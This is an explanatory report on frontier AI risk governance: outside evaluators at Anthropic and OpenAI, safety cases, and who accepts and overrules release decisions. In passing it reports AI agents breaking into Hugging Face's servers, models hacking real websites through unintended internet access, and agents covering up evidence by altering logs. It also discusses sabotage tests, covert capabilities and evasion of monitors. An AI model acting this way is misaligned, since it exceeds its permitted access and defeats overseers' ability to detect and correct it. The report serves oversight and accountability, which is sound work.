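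METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

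METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism that nobody outside Anthropic could have made without access to the private version.

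Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, but it is hard to know how much METR's work contributed.

The main weakness of the arrangement was the limit on what METR could publish. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who worries about the pace of AI development. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible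 interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic's policy requires much less outside review than METR has done. GovAI explains that the February 2026 version required outside review of a risk report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged its own redactions to the report to be significant. A highly capable model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. The reviewer's job includes assessing whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

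Under these conditions, Anthropic could publish without a review either a heavily redacted report on a model just below the bar or a complete but badly argued report on a model above it. The faults that METR found in the February survey had nothing to do with redactions, so this rule could easily have missed them. The policy also requires a third party to check each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but a company can follow every procedure and still underestimate a risk.

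Anthropic defended the narrow rule by arguing that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them, and that in the meantime the company would "effectively be grading its own homework".

In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained powers to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which partly answered this criticism. Anthropic also formalised a requirement to brief the trustees regularly. The trustees can now request a review that Anthropic's executives would rather avoid. However, Anthropic still proposes the reviewer. The trustees can reject a friendly candidate but cannot appoint a tougher one. They also rely heavily on the company's briefings to know when a review is worth requesting.

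### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced the first arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, ideally with access close to an employee's. OpenAI chose four organisations for this first phase.

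| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model, to help OpenAI monitor and debug training | The model's internal workings, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
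| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and manipulation | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, and safety case documents |

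**Scoping.** OpenAI and each assessor agree on what the assessor will examine, and the assessor has some freedom within that scope. METR can set its own priorities, but only for one training run. Apollo has six people for four months and will test specific claims, such as the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. The first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it will do little to check OpenAI's estimates of how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

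Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) compares it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI pays for the computing power but does not pay Transluce. Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

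**Staff interviews.** OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find proof in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publicly say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

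This rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistaken memory published as fact. The approved list is harder to defend. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. A worried employee may well decide not to talk to an assessor if the company will know about it.

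**Disputes.** Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If the usual route fails, it can raise concerns with the SSC directly. Transluce can therefore bypass the managers whose work it is criticising, but its terms include no power to delay a release.

OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it assesses. These rules matter because the field is small and people move between evaluators and developers. Of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at AISI. Such moves spread expertise, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer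 soon has a reason to assess it leniently.

**Publication.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar redactions, but cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The SSC will receive the full version. Apollo has argued that the Hugging Face break-in arose during development, long before a test of a finished model could have caught it. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could tell the SSC but not the public.

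OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is one of the seven principles it issued in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give companies this time, because publishing a way around a safeguard before the company has repaired it would help attackers. A delay makes less sense for a finding that OpenAI's tests are poor, which no attacker could use directly. A long delay in that case would mainly keep the criticism out of the news during a launch.

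OpenAI therefore keeps the power to select the assessors, approve their staff, decide on further access, limit their conversations and redact their evidence. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. The terms support that conclusion, though they are much better than giving assessors a few weeks with a finished model.

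### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

METR's most sensitive work for OpenAI began before any of these protocols existed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, METR helped investigate the break-in. On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal on how independent researchers could investigate incidents in which AI agents act against their developers' intentions. It outlined which questions an investigation should answer, what access it might need and how to share the findings. On September 30, Chris Painter, by then METR's president, gave the US Senate written testimony on the break-in.

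Unlike a tester, who can rerun an experiment, an investigator has to reconstruct a single event from witnesses' memories and the records the company kept. METR warned in October that AI agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems. If agents can alter the logs, even an investigator with full access might not find out what they did.

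OpenAI also had no settled rules for working with outside investigators. Korbak and colleagues called the investigation "without precedent" and wrote that close communication with outsiders was essential to building trust. OpenAI later dismissed Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, it illustrates a weakness in relying on goodwill, which is that an investigator's access can depend on a few helpful employees. Written rules would protect those employees as well as the company's secrets.

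### Can evaluators afford to be critical?

Under nearly every arrangement here, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report might not get access to the next model, and the developer doesn't have to explain why. METR avoids one form of pressure by taking no payment for this work, but it still needs the companies' models, data and tokens. An evaluator could soften its wording or choose safer questions to keep its access, and readers would struggle to tell.

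Supporters of permanent access can reply that it makes this dependence visible. When a developer invites evaluators one launch at a time, outsiders can't tell why an invitation is missing. If an evaluator has permanent access, they will notice when it loses it. The newer agreements make smaller decisions visible too. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, Apollo can report that OpenAI would not confirm a statement, and METR can reveal that Anthropic hid evidence.

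This reply is sound but incomplete. METR criticised Anthropic in May and returned to the company in August, which suggests that criticism does not automatically end access. But people who learn that a company refused a request still don't know what the evaluator would have found, and a refusal has little consequence for the company unless a regulator, a customer or its own board reacts. OpenAI's arrangements also aren't permanent. Transluce intends to follow its six weeks with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details, so OpenAI could still end the relationship quietly by failing to agree on terms.

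Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about access, because every outsider who holds their secrets is another possible target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. Working on the developer's devices, as Transluce will, reduces this risk without restricting what the evaluator can conclude.

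### Standards and money

Each developer currently negotiates its own terms with each evaluator, and the developer usually has the stronger position. A common standard would give evaluators terms to cite when they negotiate. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, which sets out the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it had at OpenAI, so readers can see where those conditions fell short of the standard.

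Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, then report publicly. A claim such as "our monitors cover every internal use of this model" is much easier to check than a general assurance that the model is safe. But a developer that writes its own claims can leave out those that would fail, so evaluators need to help choose them. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence the developer's decisions.

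Standards don't determine who pays evaluators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which shows that an evaluator can find substantial funding without charging the companies it assesses. Few evaluators could count on raising that much, and funders can lose interest. Under pooled funding, developers would instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. If five developers each contributed $20 million a year, the body would have $100 million to spend. Because the body would hire the evaluators, no company could punish a critical one by cancelling its contract. The contributions would need to be compulsory or fixed for several years so that companies couldn't cut them after a bad report. The evaluators would still need each developer's permission to examine a model before release, unless the law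 gave them a right to do so.

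## Does a written safety case keep the roles apart?

Whoever does the testing, the person who decides needs the results in a usable form. One such form is a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough. The writer has to set out every step, so a reader can see where someone chose a limit, measured something or guessed. A safety case keeps the roles apart only if different people control those steps, but at AI developers a small group of employees usually writes most of the argument.

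### The parts, and who handles them elsewhere

A safety case usually has five parts:

1. A top claim, such as "this chatbot will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon".
2. Sub-claims that together should make the top claim true, such as "the model refuses dangerous requests" and "monitoring catches the ones it answers".
3. Evidence for each sub-claim, such as test results.
4. Assumptions that the argument needs but does not prove, such as that nobody has stolen the model.
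5. Known objections, which engineers call defeaters, with a reply to each.

A critic can attack the evidence for a sub-claim, or accept every sub-claim and deny that the top claim follows, for instance because the writer missed a way the system could cause harm.

In industries that use safety cases, the company that runs the dangerous system normally writes the case and must convince someone with the power to refuse. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. An operator cannot run an installation until the regulator accepts its case. At British nuclear sites, company assessors who did not work on the case challenge it first, and the regulator can then withhold permission for major steps. The operator stays responsible for the risk even after the regulator agrees.

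### Proposals for AI

Two papers from 2024 shaped most of the later work on AI safety cases. One of them, *Safety Cases* by Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. For very advanced systems, a developer might defer to other AI systems whose judgement it has good reason to believe. The first kind is the easiest to support, but it stops working as models become more capable.

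Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divided a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They suggested that developers use safety cases to make their own decisions and that regulators use them to check compliance. They saw flexibility as a major benefit, because a developer can choose the methods that suit the system. But that flexibility also lets the developer pick the objective, the method and the evidence, and so define and measure the risk before anyone else reads the case. An oil company has similar freedom, but it has to satisfy a regulator.

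Since 2025 researchers have paid more attention to how a safety case can fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist of defeaters (reasons an argument may fail) for the argument that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. One is that a term changes meaning within the argument, as when "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) has a stricter meaning in the top claim than in the claims supporting it. Another is that two cases each look sound alone, but one relies on an assumption that the other contradicts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises the AI field for building its own version of safety cases with too little attention to established safety engineering. The paper reworks earlier sketches into a case about a model that might deceive its developers and could help with weapons of mass destruction.

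In 2025, Clymer and a different group of colleagues published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. In it, a developer pays red-teamers to get around the safeguards, records how much effort they need, and uses the result to model how many real attackers would give up.

### An invented misuse case

A much simpler calculation shows where the roles come in. Suppose a developer's policy allows at most 0.0001 successful catastrophic attacks a year through its model, or one every 10,000 years, and the safety team estimates the other numbers in the calculation.

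| Number | Value | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on successful attacks a year | 0.0001 | The definer |
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | The measurer, though the definer decides what counts as "serious" |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the model's refusals | 2% | The measurer, from red-teaming |
| Chance that monitoring then misses it | 1% | The measurer, from tests of the monitor |
| Chance that the attacker then succeeds | 10% | The measurer, mostly from expert judgement |

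The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0002 a year, or one every 5,000 years. That is twice the limit, so the safety case fails. The executive who accepts risk controls none of these numbers and can only refuse the release, ask for better safeguards or override the policy.

Now suppose the chance that monitoring misses a bypass falls to 0.4%. The total drops to 0.00008 and the case passes. Engineers might have built a better monitor, which would make the model safer. But the testers might have replaced the old test with an easier one, or someone might have decided that an alarm raised within a day counts as a catch. The calculation looks the same whichever of these happened, so a reader needs to know who changed the figure and why.

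The amount of testing matters too. If the monitor missed 4 bypasses out of 1,000, the measured miss rate is 0.4%, but a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.9% could have produced the same result by luck. At 0.9% the total is 0.00018, which fails, so whether the total passes again depends on how the definer treats the error margin.

All of these versions assume that the 1% is the monitor's miss rate for attempts that have already got past the model's refusals, but this assumption isn't in the table. Testers might instead have measured the rate on ordinary dangerous requests, which are easier to spot. Suppose a disguise that gets past the model, such as presenting the request as a chemistry exercise, also gets past the monitor half the time. Expected successes then rise to 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.01 a year, or one a century, which is 100 times the limit.

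One team could have measured the refusals correctly and another the monitor, and multiplying their results would still be a mistake. Whoever writes the safety case decides how to combine the results, so a company can separate the people who define risk from the people who measure it and still leave the most important number to someone neither group checks.

### Anthropic's first attempt

The fullest public example from 2025 is a practice run. Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Claude Opus 4 had not crossed it, but *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) showed roughly what such a case might look like. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but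 not deliberate misuse by people. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) described six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people.

The top claim was that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic (2025) supported it with three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It still made basic arithmetic errors and called software functions that did not exist.
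- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when instructed to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next, though it might still do clearly misaligned things in rare cases.

For the second claim, Anthropic used SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 could reason in writing before acting, it always mentioned the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not highly confident in this evidence, because better prompting might have noticeably improved the model's performance.

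Anthropic then applied the three claims to nine pathways to catastrophe. In one, a model poisons the training data of its successors, and in another it copies itself to computers outside the company. For each pathway, Anthropic judged how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's monitoring and the details of the pathway. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking secrets to harm the company, a pathway it also considered the furthest from a catastrophe.

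The authors didn't agree on a probability. They also chose the title "risk report" over "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk, not arguing that Anthropic had met a target set in advance. In the invented example, this would mean estimating the total in words and leaving out the limit. This is more honest than inventing a limit to fit the result, but without a limit, no estimate can be too high to pass.

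Who did what is unusually clear. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it for Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed it from outside. Both sets of reviewers endorsed the conclusion but questioned parts of the argument. METR thought it possible but unlikely that Opus 4 did some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. The issues listed in METR's review fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft to 3 and 9 in the final version, partly because Anthropic had revised the report in between. The authors didn't accept every remaining criticism and published without waiting for agreement.

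Anthropic released Opus 4 in May and published this report at the end of October, when it already had two newer models that the report did not cover. Nobody had to rely on the report to approve a release, so the exercise shows little about whether a safety case can restrain a company.

Writing the safety case did change how Anthropic worked. The company found that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which made that reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic reduced this pressure in later models so that future safety cases could rely more on their written reasoning. A developer that only reported test scores would have had less reason to notice the problem, because the scores looked good.

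### From a practice run to a regular report

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The first, on Opus 4.6, came out shortly after that model's launch. Anthropic's February 2026 policy then introduced regular Risk Reports, each covering several models and several kinds of danger.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the argument about misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has much the same form as the invented calculation, with words in place of most of the numbers. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and, for each, multiplies the chance that it exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

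| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with chance | Low |

These ratings cover eight listed pathways. Anthropic adds two terms, one for pathways it hasn't listed and one for misalignment that someone creates on purpose, and rates both low. Its main argument for the first rating is that its staff tried hard to think of other pathways.

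Most of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without getting caught. If the claim is true, staff not having seen hidden misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. Several of the low ratings rely on this claim, so they would all lose support if it were false. The invented example had the same problem when one disguise fooled both the model and the monitor.

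Mowshowitz, in a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges this dependence. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. In one of Anthropic's own tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. It had missed behaviour that the models made no special effort to hide, which is strong evidence against relying heavily on the absence of warnings.

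Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The final rating therefore depended on how far Anthropic trusted those arguments. That was sensible, but a reader who checked every step of them would not have reached the same rating.

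The August report also revealed a gap in the previous one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors had no screening that could stop even a fairly unskilled attacker.

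Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from the company's own staff or from deliberate red-teaming. Employees read the other 62 and a sample of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now believes that similar gaps are more likely to exist.

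The February report did not cover these platforms because its authors had not thought of them as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the danger its models posed in February from very low to low. Someone needed to ask where the filters were switched off. Better tests of the filters would not have helped, since they may have worked perfectly wherever they were switched on.

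### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind write

OpenAI's staff split the argument into two reports for the Safety Advisory Group, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could still happen, matches each to a safeguard, and gives evidence that the safeguard works. With two reports instead of one, a reader can accept that a model is dangerous without having to judge the safeguards at the same time.

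The Preparedness Framework suggests claims a Safeguards Report might make, such as that the model resists jailbreaks or that monitoring would catch misuse. But if the threat model that the group approved leaves out an attack, the report can meet its own standard and still miss the danger. Outsiders mostly see summaries in the safety documents that OpenAI publishes with its models, so they can't easily check whether the group ever sent back a weak argument.

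When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, the company reviews what its framework calls a "safety case" before releasing the model externally. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A launch review doesn't cover this earlier use, and a model can influence its successors long before any customer uses it.

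Its researchers also published an example in 2025, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that a model can't do serious harm by scheming unless it can get around oversight and understands its own situation well enough to know when to try. They built 5 tests of the first ability and 11 of the second, and the models they tested did not show worrying levels of either. The argument is easy to follow and challenge, which is a strength. But the same people designed the tests, wrote the safety case and decided how low a score had to be to count as reassuring.

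### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. A project team at the Ministry of Defence had accepted it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had served as the independent adviser.

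Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Fuel could reach a very hot pipe, and parts of this design had been in service for decades. The people working on the case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without properly checking it.

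The Nimrod safety case formally separated these roles more than any AI developer's safety case does today. One organisation wrote the argument, a second checked it and a third accepted it. The separation failed because all three expected the same conclusion and none had the job of looking for a different one.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general version of this criticism in 2011. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and discount contrary evidence, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis. She also noted that there was little hard evidence that safety cases improve safety.

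This bias can easily affect AI developers. When Anthropic's staff wrote about Opus 4, the company had been selling it for months, so a finding of high risk would have meant that their employer had already made a serious mistake. The August report is some evidence against such bias, because Anthropic raised one rating, corrected another and described failures that it could have kept quiet. However, the difference between "very low" and "low" has no automatic consequence under Anthropic's policy, so the company had less to lose by being honest than if a release had depended on the rating.

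The best defence of safety cases is that confirmation bias affects every kind of assessment, and an explicit argument at least gives critics something to challenge. Buhl and colleagues similarly recommend writing a case to stress-test a risk assessment. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop thinking of safety as the conclusion they had to reach. Anthropic's term "risk report" is close to his suggestion. A better name may change how authors approach the work, but they still have the same employer.

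### Paying someone to argue the other side

A simple remedy is to make authors answer awkward questions about their safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes that they ask whether they looked for evidence against the claim, and whether evidence that seems to support it has another explanation. METR's request that Anthropic identify which pieces of evidence were critical has a similar purpose. If authors commit before testing to a result that would invalidate the case, it is harder for them to explain it away afterwards. Anthropic also promises in its current policy to make a "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. Under all these measures, the authors are still looking for flaws in their own work.

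Clymer and colleagues went further in 2024. They proposed that a separate team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, for the decision-maker to read alongside the safety case. In the invented example, the first team reports that the monitor misses 0.4% of bypasses and that the release passes. The second team would try to show that the release fails. It would challenge the assumption that the two layers fail independently, which justifies multiplying their miss rates, by looking for a disguise that beats both, and would report a miss rate of 1%.

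Anthropic's Stress-Testing team reviewed a finished draft for the pilot. A reviewer tends to examine the pathways already in the draft, whereas an opposing team starts without a list, so it has a better chance of noticing contractors who use the model with its filters off. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's list of eight pathways. The company already knew the list when it built its defences, so success against those eight is weak evidence of how it would cope with a danger it hadn't expected. A team that kept its own list secret until the safeguards were finished would provide a fairer test.

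For this to work, the second team needs the same data as the first and enough time to use it. It should not report to the people who wrote the first case, and its members should not be punished for winning. The decision-maker should also have to answer the opposing case in writing, because otherwise it can become a formality, as QinetiQ's role did.

The main objection is that a second full report would take too long. The pilot report took six months, and Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so the models a second report describes might be out of date by the time it is finished. But the opposing team doesn't need to argue about everything. If a handful of people spent a month attacking the claim about covert capabilities, they would test most of Anthropic's argument about misalignment.

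Anthropic has tried a much faster kind of criticism. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack messages and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude judged the misalignment section largely faithful but said one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an important incident instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not delay the report to address them.

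The review was useful because few people could read that much material in a month. But it can't support the report's most important claim, that the model lacks strong covert capabilities. A model that had them could write a misleading review as well as hide its other behaviour, so the review would be least reliable if the claim were false.

Claude's review also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. So Anthropic already had employees who could have written a case for each side. Publishing both cases, with redactions where necessary, would have let readers judge how close the decision was.

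## Who accepts the risk at each company, and who can overrule them?

At the leading developers, an executive or a small group of executives reads the safety case and decides whether to go ahead. The companies differ more in whose agreement those executives need, who learns of the decision, and who could reverse it.

### OpenAI: a group that advises and an executive who decides

Under the Preparedness Framework, a launch at OpenAI goes through five steps:

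1. Safety staff send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) their report on the model's capabilities. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final call.
2. The SAG decides that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, the SAG reads the report on safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones or a more limited release.
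4. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The third step produces only a recommendation. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for this rule, because without it the SAG would have an unintended veto over any launch it hadn't finished discussing. But the rule also lets the CEO launch on Friday when the SAG has a good reason to ask for four more weeks of red-teaming.

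That would be an override, and it would leave an internal record because OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can usually request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it does not specifically promise to disclose that the SAG disagreed.

The CEO or a delegate also appoints the SAG's chair, who has the last word within the group. OpenAI expects the role to rotate and argues that one-year terms bring in fresh perspectives. But with such short terms, a member who opposes a launch may need the same executive to reappoint them a few months later. The SAG is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it seems ill-suited to a group that may need to recommend a major disruption.

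Under OpenAI's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, the company records why the remaining risk of each covered model is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. For example, if the justification for a release depends on a filter that nobody has managed to get around, and someone then publishes a reliable way around it, the document shows that the company needs to decide again. The board of OpenAI's Irish company oversees these risks for the European Union, but the CEO still makes release decisions, because the framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for how those decisions work.

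### Anthropic: two signatures

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make release decisions together. On paper, this makes the RSO much more powerful than the SAG, because the CEO can't approve a release alone. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree.

A second signature is most useful as a check when the two people have different interests. Anthropic's first two RSOs, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders of the company, as is its CEO, Dario Amodei. The policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff" and does not specify who designates them. Unlike the chief risk officer that Campos and colleagues propose, the RSO shares responsibility for accepting the risk. The RSO does have some influence before a model is ready to launch, by reviewing major contracts and making sure that safety work has enough resources.

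The current policy fixes one weakness in the complaints channel. Staff who suspect a violation can now take it to an executive who does not report to the RSO, and the board gets quarterly updates on all such complaints, including unfounded ones.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive a risk report only after the two executives have approved it, unless the decision relies heavily on an argument about competitors. The board can still overrule the CEO, as at any company, but to do so it has to learn of the decision early enough and have enough evidence. Anthropic's board depends heavily on management for both, because the company's risk reports still largely rely on self-reporting, as GovAI points out.

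### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies' 2025 frameworks give less detail about who decides. Google DeepMind requires a "corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before general release, and names several internal councils as examples, including its AGI Safety Council. At Meta, senior leaders decide. At Microsoft, staff submit the test results with a recommendation that covers the residual risk and the benefits. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then make the final decision. xAI planned to give each major risk an owner, as Campos and colleagues recommend, but its framework did not clearly assign the release decision.

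| Company | Who defines the risk | Who measures it | Who accepts it | Who can reverse that | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CEO or delegate, after SAG review | Safety staff, with the SAG judging the results | CEO or delegate | The board, advised by the SSC | CEO or delegate appoints the SAG; the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors |
| Anthropic | The board, on a proposal from the CEO and RSO | Staff experts | CEO and RSO | The board | The LTBT elects most of the board; the founders' share decides the rest |
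| Google DeepMind | The company | Developers and a separate internal testing group | An internal council | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | The company | Staff, with outside experts | Senior leaders | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | The company | Staff | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | The board has general oversight | Not specified |
| xAI | The company | Staff | Not clearly assigned | Not specified | Not specified |

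Someone may still be able to reverse a decision where the overruling authority is "Not specified." Google DeepMind's executives answer to Alphabet's management, and Meta's answer to Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes. But these are the ordinary powers of a boss or an owner, and none of the four companies has put a body with a specific safety mandate above its executives. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

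### How twelve frameworks scored

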